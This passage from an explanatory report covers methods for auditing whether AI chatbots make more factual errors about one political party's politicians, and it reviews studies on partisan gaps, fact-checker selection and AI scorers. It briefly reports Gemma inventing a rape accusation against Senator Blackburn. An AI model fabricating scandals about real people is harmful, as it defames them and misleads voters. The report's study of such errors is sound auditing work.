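Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so most later versions are automatic. *VERISCORE* (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with Google Search instead of Wikipedia alone. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single AI agent to split text into claims, search for evidence and judge each claim.

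Splitting an answer into claims gives inconsistent results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran VERISCORE twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026). If one detail in "Elected to the state senate in 1987 as a Republican" is wrong, the phrase could count as one false claim, or as two true claims and a false one. A single invention can also produce several false claims, as Gemma's story about Senator Blackburn and the state trooper did. An auditor can limit these problems by counting claims that depend on the same invention as one error, and by reporting the share of false answers as well as the share of false claims.

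Each claim in a paragraph can also pass a fact-check while the paragraph as a whole is false. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that mixed up different people with that name. Wikipedia supported every fact, so the paragraph scored 100%. A model that attributes a namesake's criminal record to a congressman could pass the same way unless the scorer checks that each reference is about the right person.

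### Claims that no source mentions

FActScore gives the same label to a claim that Wikipedia contradicts and one that Wikipedia doesn't mention. An audit of politicians should separate these two cases, but it can't count only contradicted claims as errors. Sources usually don't contradict an invented scandal, because few pages say that a politician was never accused of something. Before Blackburn complained about Gemma's story about her, sources probably contradicted nothing in it except the wrong campaign date.

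A more useful test is whether the claim would have left a trace if it were true. A rape accusation against a sitting senator would have made the news, so if a thorough search finds nothing, the scorer can count the model's claim that there was one as a fabrication. A speech at a county fair in 1996 might have left no trace online, so a claim about one is unverifiable if the search finds nothing. The test is weaker for a state legislator whose local newspaper has closed.

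The way an auditor counts unverifiable claims can determine whether the audit finds a difference between the parties. Suppose a scorer checks 100 claims about each party. For party A, 85 are supported, 5 are contradicted and 10 are unverifiable. For party B, the counts are 70, 5 and 25. Both parties have an error rate of 5% if all the unverifiable claims are true, but the rates are 15% for A and 30% for B if all of them are false. If the auditor publishes only one of these calculations, readers can't tell how much the result depends on the auditor's choice.

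### Records, reported events and characterizations

*Records* are claims about things such as votes, dates, offices and election results. *Reported events* are claims about what happened, or what someone alleged, according to news coverage or documents. For an allegation, the scorer checks whether someone made it and whether the model described it correctly, but doesn't have to decide whether it is true. Describing an investigation as a conviction is an error even if the politician is guilty.

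*Contested characterizations*, such as "extremist" or "champion of working families", don't belong in an error rate. Min and colleagues assume that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the reference supports a fact, which fails for such words. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, gave a rating of False to Donald Trump's description of Zohran Mamdani as a "communist". *PARTISAN TILT* (2025), from the conservative media-watchdog site NewsBusters, complained that Democrats call Trump a "fascist" without being fact-checked. An auditor who ruled on both words would mostly be measuring their own views.

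Many sentences combine a factual claim with loaded wording. In "She voted to gut Medicare", the scorer can check the vote, but the word "gut" belongs in a measure of sentiment.

### PolitNuggets and little-known officials

References are scarcest where models make the most errors. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Zhu (2026), in *PolitNuggets*, used AI agents to build references for 400 politicians, half of them US legislators and half cabinet members from other countries. The agents searched the web for each politician's career, education, party posts and relatives. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, checked every fact they proposed against the pages they had saved. Zhu pooled the supported facts into a reference biography and added more as later runs found them, so that systems would not lose points for true facts the reference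 had lacked. The references now contain more than 10,000 facts.

Zhu used two matching rules. The loose rule requires a career entry to have the right role, organization and years. The strict rule also requires the exact title and months that are within one month of the correct ones. For example, one agent dated Erik Solheim's time as head of the UN Environment Programme from January 2016 to November 2018, while the reference has him starting in June 2016. This entry passes the loose rule but fails the strict one, although "January" may only have been a placeholder for a month the agent didn't know.

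The table shows results for Grok 4 Fast, the best of the four models that Zhu ran as agents, when it started from each politician's Wikipedia page. The table covers only facts that were missing from Wikipedia.

| | US | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Model's entries that matched, loose rule | 89% | 87% |
| Reference entries that the model found, loose rule | 70% | 62% |
| Model's entries that matched, strict rule | 60% | 57% |
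| Reference entries that the model found, strict rule | 45% | 40% |

Changing the matching rule raises the share of US entries that fail to match from 11% to 40%, so an error rate means little unless readers know which rule was used. The agents also left out much more than they got wrong. These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. Without documents to read, the same models did far worse. They scored between 0.15 and 0.25 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the first two rows of the table, compared with 0.77 for Grok 4 Fast on US politicians.

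Zhu compared countries rather than parties, but an audit could use the same method if it dealt with two weaknesses. First, the judging model had instructions to choose "likely_true" when evidence was thin or ambiguous. A check of 2,243 accepted facts with a separate search service found that 82 (3.7%) were false. That rate is low but higher than many party gaps an auditor might look for, and a lenient judge probably accepts more falsehoods about politicians with little coverage. Second, the pooled reference contains only what the agents found. If a politician's career has 30 facts and the agents together find 15, a model that finds 12 of those 15 appears to have found 80% of the facts, when the real figure is 40%. If one party has more obscure politicians, the test will miss more omissions about that party.

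### Sources of truth

*Official records* are the best reference for votes, election results, terms of office and convictions. They omit accusations that never reached a court or an ethics committee, and they cover incumbents better than challengers. Official biographies are riskier, because a politician's own office often writes them and leaves out scandals. If a scorer relies on them, true claims about scandals will look unsupported, and the model will appear to make more errors about the party with more real scandals.

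Wikipedia is easy to search and covers careers and major events, but using it as the only source can cause accurate claims to be counted as errors. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in AI-written biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The loss is likely to be greater for people with short articles, so a party with many newcomers would get a higher measured error rate even if the model were equally accurate about everyone. Models also learn from Wikipedia, so checking against it can't catch falsehoods they learned there.

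*Professional fact-checkers* can settle rumours and disputed claims that no official record covers. However, they mostly check what politicians say, while an audit requires checking what a model says about politicians. Most politicians also have no fact-checks.

*Agreement among models* is easy to check for every politician. If three models each get a question wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. But if they all learned from the same mistaken article, they could all be wrong together 20% of the time. Agreement is therefore least reliable for politicians covered by only a few sources and for false stories that have spread widely. Disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, so comparing models is a reasonable way to find claims that need a closer look, but it can't establish whether those claims are true.

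### Do fact-checkers choose statements fairly?

Republicans fare much worse than Democrats on PolitiFact's six-step scale, which runs from True to Pants on Fire. NewsBusters found that 110 of PolitiFact's 130 ratings of Republican officials from January to October 2025 were Mostly False or worse (85%), compared with 13 of 45 for Democrats (29%). Trump received 54 of the Republican ratings, but the share is still 79% without them.

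PolitiFact doesn't choose statements at random, so the share it rates false can't show how often a party's politicians say false things. When it rates more Republican statements false, either Republicans said more false things or PolitiFact picked more of their false statements to check. Smart Politics (2011) quoted Bill Adair, PolitiFact's editor at the time, as saying, "We choose to check things we are curious about." He also said that staff check statements they think are wrong. When researchers at George Mason University published a count of PolitiFact's ratings by party in 2013, Columbia Journalism Review noted that it could be read as evidence of Republican dishonesty or of selection bias.

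PolitiFact has rejected the charge of bias by pointing to its published methods and funding, according to Poynter, the journalism institute that owns it. PolitiFact's Ellen Hine, quoted in a critical Daily Signal column, said that staff choose from all sides but "more often fact-check the party that holds power" and people who repeatedly make misleading statements. The focus on the party in power would explain why Republicans, who held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2025, got more checks. It would not explain why a larger share of those checks came out false, but the focus on people who repeatedly mislead would raise that share if more of them were Republicans.

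*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. After adjustment for factors such as media coverage and leadership posts, Republicans received 0.03 more checks per year than Democrats (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16). Leaders received about two more per year than other members. Most members received none, and 20% of members accounted for 90% of the checks. This is good evidence against the claim that PolitiFact singles out Republican members of Congress. But the study left out presidents and didn't test whether the ratings were fair. PolitiFact could also check both parties equally often but pick the worst statements from one of them.

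*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that false statements were more likely than true ones to mention Democrats. This matters more for an audit than the argument about who lies, because an auditor who took questions from a fact-checking archive would get a larger share of false premises about Democrats and could mistake their effect for a party gap in the model.

The evidence that fact-checkers agree on verdicts is better. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's checks of Trump's statements as president with those of the *Washington Post*. The *Post* had covered 77% of the statements PolitiFact checked, and the two almost always agreed on whether a statement was false. However, the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading, which made agreement more likely. The two newsrooms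 could also share a bias.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. A Community Note appears on a post on X only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many of these notes as posts by Democrats. Users still choose which posts to write notes on, but 10.4% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts met the condition for appearing, compared with 6.8% on Democrats' posts. The study covers X users in general rather than politicians. It shows that a large gap can appear without partisan fact-checkers, so the gap in PolitiFact's ratings is weak evidence of bias.

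None of this rules out some bias in which statements PolitiFact picks. An auditor can avoid most of the problem by choosing the politicians and questions independently, and using a fact-check only when it settles a claim the model made.

### Severity

FActScore gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong birth year counts as much as an invented crime. An audit can instead weight each error by its seriousness and add up the weights. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about each party, with 48 minor errors and two invented crimes for party A and 60 minor errors for party B. Party B has more errors, but party A has the higher weighted total if an invented crime counts more than six times as much as a minor error.

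| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors count 1 | 50 | 60 |
| An invented crime counts 5 | 58 | 60 |
| An invented crime counts 50 | 148 | 60 |

Party B fares worse in the first two rows, and party A does in the third. No calculation can show whether an invented crime is 5 or 50 times as bad as a wrong date, so the auditor should choose the weights before seeing any answers. The auditor should also publish the number of errors at each level of severity so that readers can apply their own weights.

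Severity is harder to judge than truth. Markowitz and colleagues found only moderate agreement between PolitiFact and the *Post* on how deceptive a statement was, so a few broad levels with written definitions will work better than a fine scale. The most serious errors are rare, which makes comparisons between parties unreliable. If a model is equally likely to invent a crime for a politician of either party and it invents two, both will be about the same party half the time.

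### AI models as scorers

A large audit can produce hundreds of thousands of claims, too many for people to check, so the scorer is usually another AI model. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could do this. Each model received about 6,000 statements that PolitiFact had checked, and had to choose one of the six ratings or "not enough information". In a second condition, it also received the summaries most similar to the statement from a database of PolitiFact's articles. The table shows F1 averaged over the six ratings, with six summaries in the second condition.

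| Model | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (small) | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The summaries made a large difference, but each one included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among those supplied about 97% of the time. The second column therefore mostly shows that models can find the matching article and copy its rating. An auditor checking new claims about a state legislator won't have such an article. When the right summary was missing, the models often gave a rating anyway rather than "not enough information".

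The low scores in the first column probably understate how well a scorer can do today, because the models date from early 2025 or before and had to choose among six ratings, which is harder than telling true from false. Even with summaries, GPT-4o with search correctly labeled 98% of the False statements but only 64% of the Pants on Fire ones.

The search-enabled GPT models also tended to cite sources with left-leaning audiences, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. This gives Republicans a reason to distrust the models' verdicts, though it doesn't show that the verdicts were slanted. Using a model without search is no safer. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked three models to support or rebut political statements with headlines from ten news outlets. A news search found no similar headline for 3,990 of ChatGPT's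 4,096 citations. An auditor should therefore save the actual pages behind each verdict.

### When the scorer errs more about one party

A scorer can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and these mistakes are not equally common. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VERISCORE's labels. Where the two agreed, VERISCORE was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so many of the "errors" it found were not errors. A scorer is more likely to reject a true claim when there is little evidence about the politician online. A strict scorer therefore tends to overcount errors about the party with less coverage, while a lenient one like Zhu's tends to miss them.

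A scorer's *sensitivity* is the share of false claims it flags as false, and its *specificity* is the share of true claims it does not flag. Suppose 10% of a model's claims about each party are false, and the scorer flags 90% of those false claims for each party. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the true claims about party A and 8% of those about party B, its specificity is 97% for A and 92% for B.

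| Out of 1,000 claims about each party | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 100 |
| False claims that the scorer flags | 90 | 90 |
| True claims that the scorer flags | 27 | 72 |
| Measured error rate | 11.7% | 16.2% |

The audit reports a gap of 4.5 percentage points, and all of it comes from the scorer. An auditor who knows the scorer's sensitivity and specificity for each party can undo the damage:

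$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For party A, this gives (0.117 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.087 / 0.87 = 10%. For party B, it gives (0.162 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.082 / 0.82 = 10%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

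The correction works only with separate figures for each party. If the auditor used the average specificity of 94.5% for both, the corrected rates would be 7.3% and 12.7%, and the false gap would grow from 4.5 to 5.3 points. A scorer's published accuracy doesn't help, because it is also an average. Min and colleagues' best automatic scorers came within 2 points of the human score partly because their mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out over the whole test, but such mistakes may not cancel out within each party.

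To get the separate figures, people have to check a random sample of claims about each party. Ideally, the checkers would come from both parties and not know which party a claim concerns. The sample has to be large, because with only 200 true claims about party B, the estimated 8% false-alarm rate and the corrected error rate would each have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, almost as large as the gap the auditor is trying to explain. Reducing the margin on the false-alarm rate to 1 point would take about 2,800 true claims. The checkers aren't perfect either, as the two people in Amatya and colleagues' test agreed on only 78% of claims.

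Having people review every claim that the scorer flags often takes less work. In the example, they would review 117 claims about party A and 162 about party B. If the reviewers remove all the false alarms, 90 errors remain for each party, and the gap disappears. Both error rates are then slightly too low, because the scorer missed 10 false claims about each party. The comparison is still fair if the scorer misses the same share of false claims for both parties, which the auditor can test by checking a sample of the claims it accepted.

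## What tests of factual accuracy by party have found

The studies described here tested what models add to news stories, whether they accept false claims about parties, how well they know party platforms, and whether they can tell from a speech how a legislator voted. None asked a model the same questions about many named politicians and compared its errors by party. Several of the tests found gaps between parties, but the gaps don't consistently favour the left or the right, and some may come from the scoring.

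### What models add to news articles

Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, tested whether models favor one political side when they add material to the news. They took 21,727 US political articles from 2012 to 2022 from a website that gathers coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, wrote one neutral question about each article. Llama and three other models then answered it, with instructions to use only the article. A separate AI model compared each sentence of the answers with the article and flagged those that the article contradicted or did not support.

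| Share of sentences flagged | Left-leaning articles | Centrist articles | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 22.5% | 19.7% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.1% | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0% | 12.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9% | 7.7% | 7.8% |

Three models added slightly more unsupported material to left-leaning articles than to right-leaning ones, and GPT-4o mini added the same amount to both. These figures are not error rates, because a model can add a true fact it learned in training. The gaps may also reflect differences in topic, since the models added more when the subject was a presidential election, healthcare or immigration. The comparison does not adjust for how often each side's outlets cover those subjects.

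Wang and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to label text as left-leaning or right-leaning. Their main finding is that it labelled 67.5% of the flagged sentences as left-leaning. The figure was 63.2% even when the article came from a right-leaning outlet. They conclude that models add left-leaning content whatever text they are given.

That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.74. A classifier with that score could still be much better at recognizing one side than the other. Suppose half the flagged sentences were left-leaning and half were right-leaning, and the classifier labeled 92% of the left-leaning ones correctly but only 57% of the right-leaning ones, mislabeling the other 43% as left-leaning. Its F1 score would still be about 0.74, and it would label (92% + 43%) / 2 = 67.5% of the sentences as left-leaning,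 which is the published figure.

An appendix to the paper rules this out for whole articles. On 1,446 articles outside its training data, the classifier correctly labeled 77% of the left-leaning ones and 70% of the right-leaning ones. At those rates, it would label only about 53% of a balanced set as left-leaning. Correcting the 67.5% with the formula for scorer errors would raise the left-leaning share to about 80%.

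However, the researchers never tested the classifier's accuracy on single sentences. It was trained on headlines and the opening paragraphs of journalists' articles, but was used to classify single sentences by AI models. Many such sentences, like "The Senate votes next week," have no slant, but the classifier has to label them left or right, and it may usually choose left. The classifier would label 67.5% of a balanced set of sentences left-leaning if its success rate were 35 percentage points higher for left-leaning sentences than for right-leaning ones, such as 75% and 40%. A success rate that low would not be surprising for single sentences.

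The paper's numbers give some reason to suspect this. When the classifier reads whole articles, it labels 77% of left-leaning ones and 30% of right-leaning ones as left, a difference of 47 points. When it reads flagged sentences, it labels as left about 70% of those from left-leaning articles (calculated from the paper's totals) and 63% of those from right-leaning articles, a difference of 7 points. The smaller difference could arise because the models add left-leaning material regardless of the source, or because the classifier can barely detect slant in one sentence and labels about two thirds of sentences as left.

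Running the classifier on the *supported* sentences from the same answers would help separate the two explanations. Those sentences restate the article, so most of them should match its slant. If the classifier also labeled 63% of the supported sentences from right-leaning articles as left-leaning, the finding would not be evidence about what models invent. Wang and colleagues do not report this test. They argue that the classifier's random mistakes make their estimate conservative. That is true only if the classifier errs equally in both directions, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a difference.

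They also found that models were much less certain of their wording in flagged sentences than in supported ones, as one would expect if the models were guessing. Greater uncertainty was also associated with more "left" labels in DeepSeek and Llama, but not in Mistral. The evidence on labels depends on the same classifier, so it is inconclusive.

Even if the leftward slant is real, it is only weak evidence of whether errors help or hurt a party's politicians. A false statement that a Republican senator supports a carbon tax leans left, but it might hurt the senator in a primary and help in a general election. The study also does not show whether models make more errors about Republicans than about Democrats, because it sorted the articles by outlet rather than by the politicians in them.

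### False claims about German parties

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) studies leading questions that take a false version of a party's position for granted. The questions are based on 38 policy statements in Wahl-O-Mat, the German government's voting-advice site, and the official responses of four parties before the 2024 European election. One question asked whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU, the centre-right alliance, wants to replace the euro with a German currency. A good answer would point out that the CDU/CSU does not want this.

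Each false claim appeared in six versions with different verbs, such as "discover", "realise" and "regret". Three models answered each version three times, and seven people judged whether each answer rejected the claim, accepted it or was unclear. GPT-4o accepted the claim in 41% of its answers and rejected it in 38%. Mistral 7B accepted it in 64% and rejected it in 10%. Llama 3 8B gave unclear answers about half the time and rejected the claim in 21% of its answers.

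GPT-4o's results differed greatly by party. The SPD is centre-left, Die Linke is further left and the AfD is far-right. The last two rows of the table use counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| GPT-4o | AfD | Die Linke | SPD | CDU/CSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that rejected the false claim | 60.5% | 39.9% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| Answers that accepted it | 22.5% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
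| Positions GPT-4o knew firmly, out of about 37 | 24 | 18 | 11 | 9 |
| Questions on those positions where it rejected the claim all three times | 57% | 52% | 50% | 46% |

Rejecting a false claim is the right response, so GPT-4o was more accurate about the AfD than about the other parties. Its results for the two parties near the centre were almost identical, and it was more accurate about both parties further out, so this is not a simple gap between left and right.

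Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as whether it is true that the AfD favours permanent border controls. They asked the model about each position three times in its true form and three times in its false form. The third row counts the positions on which GPT-4o got all six answers right. The AfD's count was more than twice the SPD's or the CDU/CSU's.

That explains much of the gap. Across all the leading questions, GPT-4o rejected the false claim all three times for 44% of questions about the AfD and 19% of those about the SPD, a difference of 25 points. Among positions it knew firmly, the difference was 7 points. That comparison included only 24 AfD positions and 11 SPD positions, so the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

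The authors emphasize another result more. When GPT-4o had only weak knowledge of a position, it fully rejected 25% of the false claims about the AfD, compared with none for the SPD or Die Linke and 8% for the CDU/CSU. They interpret this as a tendency to dispute anything concerning the AfD, although they note that the model may be reproducing how people argue about controversial parties. But the 25% is six of 24 questions, which cover only four AfD positions.

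A model that denied everything about the AfD would also do very well on a test containing only false claims. The researchers collected answers to leading questions with true claims, which would have shown whether a model did this, but did not analyse them. The direct questions provide some evidence against it for GPT-4o, which confirmed the true version of most AfD positions three times out of three, the standard for counting a position as firmly known.

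This study comes closer than most to an adjusted gap because it compares parties at the same level of knowledge. However, it covers parties rather than politicians, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The other two models also ranked the parties differently. Llama rejected false claims about Die Linke most often (29%) and the CDU/CSU least often (10%), while Mistral rejected only 9% to 13% of false claims about each party.

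Newer models with web search handle some leading questions much better. In June 2026, ISD asked six models 50 leading questions in English about election controversies in ten US states. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of their 300 answers and affirmed it in 1%. In Spanish, the figures were 89% and 2%.

ISD's questions were easier, which partly explains the contrast with GPT-4o's 38%. Journalists and fact-checkers had already covered most of the claims ISD chose, so the models could find a rebuttal. Five of the six models failed to refute a vaguer claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. An invented scandal about a little-known state legislator would have no published rebuttal.

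ISD's results also cannot show whether models reject false claims equally well for both parties. The questions were usually about noncitizen voting, voting machines, drop boxes and fraud in mail-in voting. In recent US elections, false claims on these topics have come mostly from the right. A model could refute all of them and still accept a false claim that appeals to the left.

### Which party's positions do models know best?

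Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, ran an early test of how accurately models report party positions. They asked a version of Llama 2 how parties in Germany, France and Greece had answered a questionnaire for the 2019 European election, and grouped the results by the parties' alliances in the European Parliament. In a second test, they also gave the model the party's written explanation of its position.

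| Alliance | Given only the party's name | Given the party's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Left (GUE/NGL) | 78.5% | 83.1% |
| Greens (Greens/EFA) | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Centre-left (S&D) | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 47.6% | 59.1% |
| Far right (ID) | 67.7% | 56.0% |

Given only the names, Llama was 34 points more accurate about the Greens than about the centre-right. The gap was still 31 points when the model was also given the explanation and needed much less knowledge of the party, so having learned more about the left was probably not the main cause. Chalkidis and Brandl then tried to work out the German parties' answers themselves. They got 90% right for the Greens but only 75% for the CDU, the largest German party in the centre-right alliance. Some parties' answers are harder to work out than others', and that may account for a good part of the model's gap, although two parties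 in one country are too few to tell how much.

Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that the centre-right alliance is a "big tent" whose members disagree. The German study of leading questions fits this idea, since GPT-4o was reliably correct about fewer positions for the CDU/CSU than for any other party, and about more for the AfD and Die Linke, whose positions are probably easier to guess from their ideology. If so, an auditor who finds more errors about a broad, moderate party should check whether people also find its positions hard to predict before calling the result bias.

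The German public-sector benchmark has the most data on this question, but its published results do not compare accuracy by party. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* reports that the best of 39 models, DeepSeek R1 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini, each identified 67.1% of the 4,788 positions correctly. Always answering "agree" would have scored 47.5%. In the full account of the benchmark, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, compare accuracy by the models' developer, region and size. A model could therefore be right about 80% of one party's positions and 50% of another's without the published results showing it. Every question names a party, so the researchers could calculate accuracy by party from the answers they already have.

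They would have to watch for one trap. Models tend to say yes. When Lachenmaier and colleagues asked GPT-4o direct questions, it was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. Suppose a model with this habit knows two parties equally well, but party A agreed with 60% of the statements in a questionnaire and party B with 40%. The model's expected accuracy is then

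$$0.6 \times 89.5\% + 0.4 \times 63.6\% = 79.1\%$$

for party A and

$$0.4 \times 89.5\% + 0.6 \times 63.6\% = 74.0\%$$

for party B. The 5-point gap comes entirely from how the questionnaire's authors worded the statements. Asking about every position in both its positive and negative form, as the leading-question study did, removes the problem.

### When the model has a document to read

Chatbots that search the web answer from the pages they find, so it also matters whether they report those pages equally well for every party. *Polistemics* tests this with official party statements from the 2025 elections in Germany and the Netherlands. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage explaining a party's position and asked what that position was. Three smaller AI models then judged whether each answer represented the passage faithfully, stayed impartial and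 expressed the right amount of confidence.

When the source passage was clear, the German parties' average scores ranged from 94% to 99%. Replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" barely changed the scores for faithfulness and confidence, and mainly affected tone. This test is close to a name swap, and its results are fairly good evidence that these three models do not misreport a clear source because of which party's position it describes.

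Larger gaps appeared when the researchers gave the models worse evidence. In one condition, they removed the passage, and a model could earn full marks only by admitting that it had no evidence. GPT-5.4 did this every time. Qwen often answered from memory instead, especially about Die Linke, and its score for that party was 28 points below its scores for the others. But 79% of Qwen's answers from memory matched the party's real position. The low score mostly reflects Qwen's willingness to answer about Die Linke without evidence, and doesn't show that it got the party's positions wrong more often.

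A model can also score well while misstating a party's position. In another condition, the researchers replaced the passage with the position of a party from the other end of the spectrum, presented as the original party's own. The models' scores stayed within about one point of those with the true passage, because the scoring rewards answers that match the document, even though a user would have received a false statement about the party. If false pages about one party are easier to find than false pages about another, a model that always follows its documents will therefore make more factual errors about the first.

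Models had the most trouble with vague or contradictory passages. When two passages about the same party contradicted each other, models often failed to mention the conflict. For the BSW, a German party founded in 2024, they tended to merge the two positions into one that the party had never held. They also had recurring problems with the CDU/CSU. In the Netherlands, the gaps between parties were smaller. When the passage was missing, Qwen treated both the left-wing SP and the far-right PVV much as it had treated Die Linke. The pattern seems to depend more on the particular party than on whether it is left-wing or right-wing.

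The gaps for individual parties are based on few answers. The German data has 245 party-statement pairs, an average of 35 per party, but only 17 for the BSW. Each model usually answered once per condition, and no human checked the AI judges' verdicts.

### How members of the European Parliament voted

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing individual politicians. They matched seven years of speeches in the European Parliament with the speakers' recorded votes. Five models read speeches without the speakers' names and predicted whether each speaker had voted for or against the proposal. Half of the test votes were for and half against, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

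| Group | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left (GUE/NGL) | 75% | 66% | 47% |
| Greens (Greens/EFA) | 66% | 62% | 61% |
| Centre-left (S&D) | 88% | 74% | 89% |
| Liberal centre (Renew) | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 83% | 78% | 81% |
| Right (ECR) | 84% | 76% | 54% |
| Far right (ID) | 86% | 72% | 60% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models do best on centrist groups and worse on both extremes. This pattern fits Llama well, but GPT-4o did slightly better on the far right than on the centre-right. GPT-4o was weakest on the Greens, scoring 22 points lower than on the centre-left. With about 140 Green speeches, the margin of error is roughly 8 points, so the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

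The test measures how well models read speeches and hardly measures what they know about politicians. When the researchers removed the speech and left only the topic and the speaker's gender, GPT-4o and Llama fell to about 50% and predicted "for" nearly every time.

Llama's bias towards predicting "for" votes probably distorts the comparison between groups as well. Even when given the speeches, Llama was much better at identifying votes for a proposal than votes against. A rule that always predicts a group's usual vote is right 65% of the time, which is possible only because some groups vote against proposals much more often than others. A model biased towards "for" will do worse on the groups that often vote against, even if it interprets their speeches as accurately as those of other groups.

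GPT-4o also tended to mistake criticism for opposition. One speaker called the implementation of a policy disappointing and slow but then urged colleagues to move forward, and GPT-4o wrongly predicted a vote against. It would often make the same mistake with members who criticise a law for not going far enough but vote for it anyway. If Green members do this more than others, it could explain their low score, but the study does not test this.

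A chatbot that makes these mistakes when summarizing a speech could tell a voter that a politician opposed a law the politician voted for. An audit of that risk could use the same data, with the speakers' names included and equal numbers of votes for and against from each group.

### The election audits of 2026

Before the US midterms in November 2026, several organizations tested chatbots on election questions and reported high failure rates. Their headline results do not show whether the chatbots made more errors about Republicans or Democrats.

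ISD collected 2,400 answers, and most of its questions were about voting procedures. In English, 6% of the answers to these ordinary questions were inaccurate, 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete or unclear. The share that was accurate and complete fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Some errors could keep people from voting, such as the wrong date for Election Day, which Meta's model gave twice. ISD compared models, languages and states, and a wrong deadline is not an error about a politician of either party. *AI and Elections*, from States United, likewise tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions and found their answers incomplete and inconsistent.

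Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a broader audit, in which experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects. For questions about the midterms, 90% of the answers were materially flawed, which could mean a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error, so more than half of the election answers failed only for other reasons.

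Neither figure is broken down by the party of the candidate asked about. A 36% error rate could mean 36% for both parties or, if the questions were divided evenly between them, 26% for one and 46% for the other. The 36% rate also cannot be compared directly with the much lower rates from ISD, because the two audits asked different questions and scored the answers differently.

McQue (2026) reported for NPR the day before the election that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). These errors and recommendations could affect an election, but they are not false statements about candidates.

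The simplest way to compare parties in such an audit is to ask about the two leading candidates, as the news site Proof News did in 2024 with Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Voters care most about these answers, and a large gap in errors between the nominees would deserve attention in itself. But the gap could reflect differences between the two people rather than their parties. Trump had already been president and had decades of press coverage, while Harris became the nominee only about three months before the election. A model trained before then could make more errors about her campaign even if it treated Democrats and Republicans the same.

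## Refusals and omissions

An audit that counts only false claims misses refusals and omissions. If a model declines to discuss one party's senators, or leaves bribery convictions out of their profiles, it may make very few errors about them and score well, yet still leave voters badly informed.

### Why a model declines to answer

When a chatbot declines a question, the language model may not have written the reply. Many companies run a separate filter that checks the user's question or the model's draft and blocks anything that breaks a rule. The user then sees an error or a message that the company wrote in advance. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call this "active moderation". In 2024, for example, Microsoft's Copilot answered many election questions with "Looks like I can't respond to this topic." A company can also train the model to decline certain subjects,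 in which case the model writes each refusal and the wording varies. Or the model may lack the information and reply that it can't answer.

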